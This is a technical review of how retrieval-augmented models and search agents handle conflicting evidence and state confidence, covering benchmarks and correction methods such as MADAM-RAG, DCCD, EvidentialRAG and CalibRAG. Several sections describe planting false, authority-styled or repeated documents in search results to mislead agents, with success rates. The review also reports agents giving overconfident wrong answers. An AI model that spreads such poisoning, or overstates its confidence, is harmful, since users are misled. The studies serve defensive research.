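Suppose a model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium and wrongly answers "Wembley Stadium". If it keeps that answer after reading a document that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should rise. If it switches to "Old Trafford", its uncertainty should be lower than it was for "Wembley Stadium".

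Soudani and colleagues tested two kinds of estimate. The first kind uses token probabilities. Predictive entropy, for example, takes B sampled answers and averages their negative log-probabilities:

PE = −(1 ÷ B) × Σ ln P(answer | prompt)

A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Garman" and "Matt Garman" do not count as a disagreement. Sampling-based estimates need only the text of the answers. The researcher asks the same question several times, measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and takes more variation as a sign of greater uncertainty.

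Existing estimates satisfied only two of the five axioms and broke the other three in most cases, probably because they measure how firmly the model settles on an answer, not whether the evidence supports it. A document can raise the probability the model assigns to an answer and make repeated samples agree on it, whether or not the answer is correct.

The negatively changed axiom shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a model gives a right answer from memory, then misreads a document and confidently gives a wrong one. Its uncertainty should rise, but its token probabilities may be higher than before and its samples may agree more closely. Uncertainty estimates based on these measures don't check the answer against the document. Soudani and colleagues therefore adjusted the estimates according to the relation between document and answer, which raised AUROC overall.

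*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) adds that the meaning of token uncertainty depends on what the search finds. If the documents cover the question, a low token probability can indicate that they do not support a claim. If the documents don't cover the question, the model may answer from memory, and the same probability is weak evidence about the documents.

The choice of confidence measure can reverse the apparent effect of retrieval. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work by Soudani's group found that retrieval raised the ECE of most token-based and sampling-based estimates. In *NOVA*, retrieval lowered the ECE of verbal confidence. An operator who checks only one measure could reach the wrong conclusion about another.

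*NOVA* and the biomedical study both measured how adding contradictory evidence changed Llama-3.1-8B's confidence. Its verbal confidence stayed about the same in *NOVA*, while its token-based confidence fell by about 6 points in the biomedical study. The different measures may explain this, but so may the different questions and documents.

The axioms assume that the documents are true and consistent with each other, so they do not cover how confidence should change when documents conflict. A natural extension would require a model's uncertainty to rise when it reads a second document that contradicts the first and is equally reliable. On average, the models in the biomedical study did become less confident when the incorrect page was added to the correct one, but their confidence fell too little.

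### Hedging in longer answers

Many RAG systems answer in prose without stating a percentage, so users have to judge confidence from the wording. *BLUFF-1000* is a benchmark that tests this kind of confidence by giving models conflicting evidence. It reports "initial indications" across seven models that the certainty of the wording did not match the quality of the sources, but describes these findings as not definitive.

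*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether longer answers acknowledge disagreement between documents. The method splits an answer into individual claims and has a language model compare each claim with every document. A claim counts as conflicted if one document supports it and another contradicts it. A more careful claim can avoid the conflict. For example, "everyone should be vaccinated" conflicts with a document about severe allergies, but "most people should be vaccinated, with some medical exceptions" does not.

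The researchers gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to hedge | Detailed rules on hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
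| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt, but the measure probably exaggerates the problem. The sentence "A reports X, while B reports Y" acknowledges the disagreement, but the method may split it into two claims and count both as conflicted. The detailed rules required models to attribute claims in this way, which may be why the rules did not help more.

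The method also treats all documents as equally reliable. On average, only 14 to 19% of the documents that took a position on a claim contradicted it, so a firm statement could be justified if most of the supporting documents were independent and reliable. The score therefore measures whether an answer reflects disagreement, not whether its confidence is calibrated.

These results extend the evidence to newer and mostly larger models, but only indirectly. *NOVA* and the biomedical study covered only small open models. Kim and colleagues tested larger proprietary models, but from 2024 or earlier. *ConflictScore* included models from 2026, though the two from OpenAI were small versions. It did not ask any model for a probability. Overconfidence in an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about how a frontier model would state its confidence.

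*ConflictScore* also tested whether models answer better when someone points out the conflict. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with search results. Telling it to consider the evidence carefully raised accuracy to 86.8%, while pointing out the conflicted claims and asking it to answer again raised accuracy to 89.0%. Among the questions where the method had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

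## Search agents and a false top result

A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries and chooses which results to read before answering. In most of the experiments so far, models had to answer from passages researchers gave them. An agent that finds two contradictory pages can look for a third, which may let it settle the conflict. If it can't, it should at least report lower confidence.

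### The Synthetic Web experiment

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested six OpenAI models on four invented worlds. They used a language model to help generate thousands of articles about fictional laws, organisations and events, spread over news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility. They dropped any question that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587.

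The agent had up to 100 rounds to run searches, each returning ten results, and open articles. Its prompt warned that articles might contain fabrications and told it to compare sources. After searching, the agent gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a short explanation. Each model attempted every question ten times under standard conditions. It made ten more attempts in which the only change was that its first search returned a false article, written for that question, as the top result. The true articles stayed in the index.

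One question is about the maximum penalty, under a fictional 2026 law, for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles give the right figure, $2.5 million. The planted article, on a low-credibility site, gives $8.7 million. It cites an invented study and dismisses $2.5 million as a common mistake based on an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o ran one search, read this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

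The table shows each figure first without the planted article, then with it. It leaves out o4-mini and o1-mini, which almost never searched and scored below 1% in both conditions.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% → 18.2% | 6.45 → 6.61 | 0.298 → 0.641 | 0.332 → 0.591 |
| o3 | 48.4% → 16.7% | 3.88 → 4.23 | 0.192 → 0.479 | 0.286 → 0.384 |
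| o1 | 39.0% → 8.4% | 1.83 → 1.86 | 0.344 → 0.646 | 0.378 → 0.519 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% → 3.8% | 1.14 → 1.13 | 0.513 → 0.726 | 0.492 → 0.638 |

The ECE figures also give a rough estimate of how confident the models were. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. For GPT-5, the sum is about 95% without the planted article and 82% with it, so its confidence fell by roughly 13 points while its accuracy fell by 47. For the other three models, the sum fell by 3 points or less, while accuracy fell by 23 to 32 points.

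High confidence may have different causes in different models. GPT-4o averaged barely more than one tool call per question, and a search counts as a call, so it must have answered more than half of the questions without opening an article. It may often have missed the contradiction. GPT-5 searched far more, and in some runs it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

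GPT-5 made only 0.16 more calls on average, though an agent that noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it would probably search more. More searching does not always help. On one question about the order of regulatory events, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls and still got the order wrong.

People did much better than the search agents with the same search tools. On a sample of 50 questions from one of the worlds, they scored 98% without the planted article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions are solvable. The participants answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the right answer when the planted article appeared. Also, 93% of 50 is 46.5, so the scoring must have been more complicated than the description suggests.

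### Whether rank was the cause

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the models rely too heavily on the top result, a tendency they call positional anchoring. Their experiment cannot test this, because the false article was either in first place or absent. To isolate the effect of rank, they would have to put the same article in fifth or tenth place and see whether accuracy recovered.

The article's text alone could explain the result, regardless of its rank. It answered the exact question in detail and gave a reason to distrust the competing answer. A model that believes the pages giving $2.5 million all repeat the same outdated draft will count them as a single mistake, even though several pages that agree would normally outweigh one that disagrees. In fixed prompts, too, changing the order of documents often had little effect on the answer.

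Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, did vary rank, though with different agents and longer tasks. They tested two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They gave the agents 100 research tasks, added documents supporting a false conclusion to the search results, and counted how many final reports endorsed that conclusion.

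No report endorsed the false conclusion when the false documents were absent, but 54.7% did after the researchers added a single one. The rank of the false documents made almost no difference. The rate was 66.2% when they were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread through the list, and 64.5% when they were at the back. It varied by no more than 6 percentage points for any of the six combinations of framework and model.

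Timing mattered much more, and later exposure misled agents more often, the opposite of what anchoring on the first thing read would predict. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw them during it, and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. The last group had little chance to check what they had read, so the result does not show that agents simply prefer recent information.

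The apparent source of a document also affected how often it misled agents. Documents written like research papers misled them in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Documents attributed to high-authority institutions misled them in 61.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for low-authority institutions. The gap between high and low authority was larger in Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google (54% against 8%). However, the researchers could not alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, which the agent may have treated differently from web pages.

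These results weaken the case for anchoring on rank, but they don't rule it out in the Synthetic Web. An agent that opens only the first result will be very sensitive to rank, while one that passes all ten results to the model may not be. GPT-4o, which made a single search, behaved more like the agent that opens only the first result. Repeating the Synthetic Web experiment with the false article at different ranks would show how much rank matters.

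### Newer models and the decision to stop

Shah and Ozgur tested no model newer than GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer one. The closest comparison is *DRNoise* (2026), which tests models, including OpenAI's later GPT-5.4, on 100 research tasks and also adds one false document to a searchable collection.

In *DRNoise*, no true document states the answer directly. In one task, the agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery records to find which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The false document is a short trade review that names a different supplier as meeting both conditions.

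| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

A false document can therefore still mislead agents built on 2026 models. The comparison with GPT-5 is loose, because a directly stated false answer has an advantage over a true one that the agent must piece together. When the *DRNoise* researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. They did not control the false document's rank either.

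In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 retrieved it and at least one true record. But it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16% of runs, down from 45%. GPT-5's effort in the Synthetic Web hardly changed, perhaps because true articles there also stated the answer directly. If agents tend to stop when they find a direct answer, a false answer will shorten the search only when no available source states the true one directly.

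*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. They tested small open agents on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. For one agent, adding eight reworded copies of a claim cut the average number of searches from 2.49 to about 1.9, whether the claim was true or false.

A larger search budget cannot help an agent that stops early. *DRNoise* expresses the chance of a false answer as

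P(false answer) = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds evidence refuting the false claim before it answers. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it has not found such evidence and δ₁ if it has. Suppose the agent needs three more pieces of evidence and has a 30% chance of stopping before each one. Even if every search succeeds, it will find all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), no matter how many searches it is allowed.

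The same formula helps explain why copied claims mislead agents. Yang, Zeng and Li added one, three or eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true passage in place. The table covers questions that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with reinforcement learning to search, had answered correctly without the copies. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the other figures, with the true passage as the refuting evidence.

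| Copies of the false claim | Found the true passage | False answers after finding it | False answers without finding it | False answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% | 35% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 72.2% | 60% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 67% |

Each search returned only three passages, so the copies could easily push the true one out of the results. If the agent had still found the true passage 72% of the time with eight copies, the formula would give 47% false answers instead of 67%. By that estimate, failing to find the passage accounts for about 20 points of the 32-point rise in false answers. The estimate is rough, because the agent may have found the passage mainly on easier questions.

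In fixed prompts, models gave extra weight to a repeated claim even though the prompt contained all the evidence. With search agents, repetition mostly kept the model from seeing the other evidence. A model that weighed every passage correctly would still make mistakes if its search returned only copies of the same claim.

GPT-5.4 handled the conflict much better when it did not have to search. With all the task records in its prompt, it answered all 100 questions correctly, and 91 when the researchers added the false document. It could evidently resolve most of these conflicts once it had the records. However, in two of the three failed runs that *DRNoise* examines in detail, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving evidence that refuted it.

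### Confidence before and after search

Search can make a model more confident in its mistakes even when no one has planted a false article or a deliberate contradiction. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on factual questions, with search as the tool, and on maths problems, with a tool for running Python code. The model answered without the tool, with a prompt that let it use the tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool.

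They measured average confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so changes in confidence could not come from comparing different questions. Each table cell gives accuracy on the full set of questions, then average confidence on that subset.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool through prompting | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
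| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

Search improved accuracy but raised confidence in the answers that stayed wrong. On Natural Questions, confidence in those answers was 0.879 without search, rose by 0.022 when the model could search, and rose by another 0.047 after search training. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from the model itself.

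Xuan and colleagues describe the rise as a marked deterioration in calibration. This fits the model's confidence in its mistakes, but calibration covers right answers too. If the model was about as confident in all its answers as in the shared mistakes, the gap between confidence and accuracy on Natural Questions would shrink from 0.72 without search to 0.56 with it, and to 0.52 after training. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the gap would grow slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69. The paper's ECE figures after training, 0.528 and 0.699, are close to these rough estimates.

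Search can narrow the overall gap between confidence and accuracy because many more answers are right. But the remaining wrong answers come with even greater confidence, so they can mislead users more.

With code, confidence in mistakes fell. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even when the results are irrelevant or false. The model may then treat the search itself, or a passage that shares words with the question, as support for its answer.

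This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate feedback as the cause. The model used search for factual questions and code for maths, so the subject changed along with the tool. Code did not make the model's confidence reliable either. Even after training, its average confidence in wrong maths answers was 0.87 to 0.89, about as high as its confidence in wrong factual answers before it could search.

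Search training may add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Yang, Zeng and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that depended only on matching the right answer, so abstaining received no more reward than a wrong answer. When they deleted the evidence needed to answer, the untrained model abstained on 47% of questions, while the trained versions abstained on 3 to 14%.

Xuan and colleagues found that better search results substantially reduced calibration error, even without the calibration rewards they later tested. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, their search-trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.8% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% with live web search. Its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimated average confidence of about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with web search. The error therefore fell because more answers were right,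 with no sign that the model had become more cautious.

### Calibration in current agents

Tests of 2026 agents have focused more on wrong answers than on confidence. The main results of *DRNoise* and of Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy or acceptance of false claims, not whether agents became less confident when their sources conflicted. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash would be as overconfident as GPT-5 was in the Synthetic Web.

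In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) exposed search agents built on 13 language models to manipulated web content, using 308 cases for each. The patterns of vulnerability differed between models, so we can't assume that all new models behave alike.

Two benchmarks released in 2025 come closer to ordinary use than the planted-document tests. BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. According to Xuan and colleagues, agents with tools had higher calibration error than models without tools on BrowseComp and another search benchmark. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. GPT-4.1 scored near zero on the hardest set, which shows how difficult the questions are but not whether the model was overconfident.

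*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search helped with questions about the economy and sport but was often useless or harmful for politics and for science and technology. The paper suggests that public web pages may contain more useful information about some subjects than others. An average over all questions would hide this difference, just as it can hide overconfidence on questions whose sources conflict.

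A single confidence figure also may not show why an agent is unsure. The agent may have found weak evidence, or it may have found good evidence and be unsure what follows from it. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to report their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer. If an agent found one page giving $8.7 million and three giving $2.5 million, low confidence in the evidence would give the user a reason to check the sources, even if the agent had settled on an answer.

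## Corrections that leave the model's weights alone

A system can give well-calibrated answers even if the model inside it is badly calibrated. The user sees only the final answer and its stated confidence, so an operator can change the prompt, the way the model picks each word, or the confidence that the system reports. Some of these corrections work on proprietary models, whose weights the operator can't change. They can also draw on information that the model doesn't use, and the operator can test them separately from the model. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internals.

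### Telling the model to look for conflict

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Cattan and colleagues compared four prompts on their 458 questions. The plain prompt contained the question and the search results. In the one-step version, they added definitions of the five categories (no conflict and four kinds of disagreement) and asked the model to name the category and answer in the same response. In the two-step version, they asked for the category first, then asked for the answer in a second prompt that included the model's choice. In the fourth, they supplied the annotators' own category, which no deployed system would have, to show how much the model could improve.

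The table averages results over five models, one of them run in two modes. The middle column covers only the 228 questions with a single right answer.

| Prompt | Response suited the kind of disagreement | Response included the right answer | Factual sentences supported by the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.5% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Category and answer in one step | 71.2% | 89.6% | 94.4% |
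| Category first, then answer | 73.5% | 89.3% | 93.6% |
| Correct category supplied | 88.7% | 89.2% | 94.1% |

The prompts changed how models presented their answers but not how often they included the right one. The second measure is lenient because a response can include the right answer alongside a wrong one. For example, one response merged a true source with a false one, saying that a season of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May 2017, and it still contains the right date.

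For Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, nearly all the improvement came from disputed questions, where the two-step prompt raised the share of suitable responses from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions without a conflict, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. Across all questions except the disputed ones, the prompt made the model slightly worse. In the 67 cases where a source was outdated or false, the share rose by only 1.6 points, or about one response.

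Prompting therefore helps most when the system should describe a disagreement and least when it has to decide which source is right. Cattan and colleagues did not measure calibration, and naming a category does not specify how confident the model should be.

### One reader per document

When all the passages share a prompt, their order and repetition can affect the answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, avoid this with MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model answers from each document. Another call to the same model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The copies then read this summary and may revise their answers. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

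The paper also introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions that each combine several problems. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth might come with documents about the basketball player (1963) and a professor of the same name (1956), along with an altered document that gives 1998. The response must include both valid years and leave out the false one. On average, a question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

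Each cell below gives accuracy first with all documents in one prompt, then with MADAM-RAG. FaithEval contains conflicting passages with one right answer, and AmbigDocs contains ambiguous questions with several right answers.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
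| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

Having copies of the model read separately seems to matter more than having them debate. With Llama-3.3-70B on FaithEval, a single round followed by the aggregator reached 37.8%, which accounts for 10.5 of the 15.8 points gained. Joining the copies' answers without an aggregator lowered the score by 19 points.

The gains were much smaller on RAMDocs, where the system must keep some conflicting answers and reject others. A copy given a false document sees the evidence against it only through the aggregator's summary. *Architecture Matters* (2026) considers an easy case for debate, giving one of ten copies a poisoned document and the other nine correct ones. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues started with two true documents, each supporting a different valid answer, and added up to three false ones that all supported the same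 wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% with a single prompt. It also fell with MADAM-RAG, but remained higher than with the single prompt.

MADAM-RAG is designed to reduce the influence of how many documents support an answer. This protects a valid answer that only one document mentions, but when the question has one right answer, several independent sources should outweigh one. Agreement between the copies of the model does not make their sources independent. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration.

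### Comparing documents at every token

A decoding method changes how a system picks each token from the model's scores. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) run the model on all the documents together and on each document separately, then use the separate runs to adjust the combined one.

Their method, DCCD, gives each document two scores between 0 and 1. For the first, q, the model judges whether the document contains enough information to answer the question, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "yes" and "no" together. The second, c, is high when the document leads the model to strongly favour a few next tokens. The method adds the two and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals. It then adjusts the raw score of every possible next token:

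new score = score from all documents + ε × (score from best document − score from worst document)

Here ε is the difference between the two documents' totals. Suppose the best document has a total of 1.5 and the worst 0.5, so ε is 1. If the token "8" has a raw score of 5 with the best document and 2 with the worst, the method adds 3 to the token's score. This multiplies the token's odds by about 20 relative to a token that has the same raw score with both documents.

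To test the method, the researchers built DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented company facts that no model could have memorised. One question asks how much a retailer reduced food waste in a particular quarter. In the smaller version, each question has five documents: one correct, one false, one outdated and two that don't answer it. The larger version has ten, including one correct, two false and two outdated.

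| Model | Five documents: ordinary decoding → DCCD | Ten documents: ordinary decoding → DCCD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% → 16.7% | 7.4% → 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% → 21.5% | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% → 20.3% | 10.9% → 12.3% |

On four standard question sets, the gains ranged from nothing to 1.7 points. The gains on DRQA are larger, but accuracy is still very low. Three of the five documents give an answer, so copying one of those answers at random would be right about a third of the time. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because a language model compared each response with a full reference statement that could contain more than the question asked for.

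The first score can filter out irrelevant documents, but when documents conflict on facts, it can't directly identify the false or outdated ones. A false document can contain enough information to answer the question just as well as a true one. Each document carried a date, so comparing dates would have helped rule out the outdated ones.

When the researchers selected documents by the second score alone, which measures how sharply a document narrows down the next token, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on five documents fell to 10.4%, below ordinary decoding. A false document can lead the model to assign a very high probability to its next word. Li and colleagues call these internal scores "confidence", but they did not test whether the final answer came with a reliable probability. The method widens the gaps between token scores, which could make token probabilities more overconfident.

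### Keeping disagreement as uncertainty

Unlike these three methods, *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) produces a confidence figure that a user could act on. It does this by scoring the passages before the model answers. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. Software then merges different wordings of the same answer.

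The scores define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible ways of dividing belief among the answers. More evidence makes it narrower. With M candidate answers, the passage's belief in answer j and its remaining uncertainty are

belief in j = evidence for j ÷ (total evidence + M)

uncertainty = M ÷ (total evidence + M)

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and a passage gives A an evidence score of 8 and B a score of 0. The passage then puts 0.8 on A and leaves 0.2 uncertain. A second passage supports B equally strongly. To combine them, the method first calculates the conflict K, which is the belief that the two passages place on incompatible answers. Here K is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The combined uncertainty is

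uncertainty = u₁ × u₂ + λK

where u₁ and u₂ are the two passages' uncertainties and λ sets how much of the conflict to keep as uncertainty. With the default λ of 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.38, or 0.42. The remaining 0.58 goes to the answers in proportion to their support outside the conflict, which is equal here, so A and B get 0.29 each.

The system tells the answering model, Llama-3-70B, to answer directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, to report the disagreement when it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and to abstain when it is 0.65 or higher. For the two passages in the example, the model must report the disagreement. Two completely certain passages that contradicted each other would produce an uncertainty of only 0.60, so the system abstains only when at least some of the evidence is weak.

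Adding a third passage of the same strength reveals a problem with the rule. The table applies the published formula to passages in different orders.

| Passages in order | A | B | Uncertainty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | Answers A |
| A, B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Reports the disagreement |
| A, A, B | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.47 | Reports the disagreement |
| B, A, A | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 | Answers A |

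The last two rows contain the same evidence in a different order, but one leads to a direct answer and the other to a report of disagreement. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference. Hossain and colleagues varied λ and the thresholds but not the order of the passages. Their rule also counts copied passages as new evidence and, as they acknowledge, treats every source as equally reliable. It leaves out the model's memory, which should determine the answer when two equal sources cancel out.

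They tested the system on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table's first row covers the benchmark's standard questions, and the other rows cover a subset with unreliable or contradictory passages. Corrective RAG is an earlier method that checks the quality of search results and takes corrective action when they look poor.

| Measure | Plain RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
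| Accuracy on standard questions | 45.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Responses with an unsupported claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts acknowledged without undue certainty | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Abstention | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| ECE | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.122 |

This is direct evidence that a system can improve calibration under conflict without retraining the answering model. How the system handles disagreement apparently matters, because ECE was 0.195 with the classical rule, which discards the conflict and rescales what is left. The system also didn't become much more reluctant to answer ordinary questions. On multi-step questions without deliberate conflicts, it abstained 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG.

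The calibration result calls for some caution because Hossain and colleagues do not explain how they scored abstentions when calculating ECE. If they counted an abstention as a wrong answer with low confidence, abstaining often can lower ECE by itself. Lower thresholds also raised abstention to 48.5% and unsupported claims to 38.2%, which is hard to explain because a response that declines to answer should make fewer claims. An independent replication would be valuable.

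### A separate forecaster

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate forecasting function to predict whether the model's answer will be right. They had found that giving a retrieved document to Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to state its confidence as a number, raised both its accuracy on Natural Questions and its expected calibration error (ECE).

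CalibRAG retrieves 20 documents. Its forecaster reads the question with each document in turn and estimates the probability that a user who relies on that document will reach the right answer. The system picks the document with the highest estimate, has the model write guidance from it, and shows the estimate as its confidence. If the highest estimate is below 50%, the system can reword the query and search again.

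The forecaster is built from a frozen copy of the answering model, with a small set of extra trainable weights and an output layer. To train it, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, which also wrote the guidance, play the user and make ten decisions from each piece of guidance. If seven were right, the target was 0.7. With b as the target and f as the forecast, the training loss was

loss = −[b × ln f + (1 − b) × ln(1 − f)]

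This loss is smallest when f equals b. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The comparison below is with Llama-3.1-8B tuned to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 10. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and Brier score.

| Questions and search method | Model tuned to state confidence | CalibRAG |
|---|---|---|
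| Natural Questions, keyword | 34.4% / 0.192 / 0.229 | 42.7% / 0.060 / 0.198 |
| Natural Questions, embedding | 36.0% / 0.183 / 0.221 | 46.6% / 0.031 / 0.207 |
| WebQA, keyword | 36.0% / 0.193 / 0.229 | 43.8% / 0.057 / 0.198 |
| WebQA, embedding | 35.6% / 0.175 / 0.214 | 44.2% / 0.097 / 0.210 |

CalibRAG improved both accuracy and calibration. The lower ECE did not come mainly from choosing better documents, since ECE on WebQA with keyword search was only 0.078 even without reranking. Brier scores improved less than ECE, so the forecaster was better at getting the overall level of confidence right than at identifying which answers were wrong.

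The forecaster, trained on general-knowledge questions, transferred better to some subjects than to others. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its ECE was about 0.27 at the default threshold, several times its ECE on Natural Questions. An operator would need to test it on their own subject before relying on its estimates.

Jang and colleagues did not test deliberately conflicting documents, and their forecaster cannot account for such conflicts because it scores each document without seeing the others. Suppose one document supports A, another supports B, and each gets an estimate of 80%. If only one answer can be right, the estimates cannot both be correct. The system would still choose one document and report 80% confidence, although two equally reliable sources would justify only 50% if memory favoured neither answer. This would be uncalibrated anchoring, now caused by the forecaster.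 The overall ECE could still be low if such conflicts were rare.

### Running costs

The table shows the work each method needs for one question with five retrieved passages, calculated from the method's procedure. Ordinary RAG needs one model call.

| Method | Model calls or passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict categories in the prompt | 1 call, or 2 if the category comes first | Text only |
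| MADAM-RAG | 12 to 18 calls | Text only |
| DCCD | 5 short checks, then 6 passes per token instead of 1 | Raw token scores |
| EvidentialRAG | 5 evaluations by a smaller model and 1 answer | Text only |
| CalibRAG | 5 scoring passes and 1 answer | Internal activations and trainable extra weights |

MADAM-RAG needs six calls per round, one for each document and one for the aggregator. It needs at least two rounds to confirm that no copy has changed its answer. The copies can run at the same time within a round, but each round must wait for the previous one, so a user may wait for up to six calls in sequence.

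Call counts overstate some of the differences in computation. Each reader sees only one document, so five readers together process about as much retrieved text as one combined prompt. A scoring pass also takes less computation than an answer because the model generates no text. However, CalibRAG scored 20 documents in its main tests, and a second search would double that number. DCCD, by contrast, does extra work for every token, which adds up to a lot of computation in long answers.

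Hossain and colleagues ran the five evaluations as a single batch and reported an average of 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for plain RAG. They also reported using 14.1 GB of graphics memory, but their system includes a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone would need about 35 GB even at four bits per parameter, so their efficiency figures may leave out part of the system.

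### What a calibrated wrapper leaves out

A wrapper is any correction built around the model. The objection that wrappers treat only the symptoms is weak for a single factual question. If answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, the user can make the same decisions whether the figure came from the model or from separate software.

The objection is stronger against a wrapper that only rescales the model's stated confidence. Lowering every figure from 90% to 60% can bring ECE to zero, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. To do that, the wrapper needs to assess the evidence, as EvidentialRAG and CalibRAG do. It then relies on another language model, which the same false passage may also mislead.

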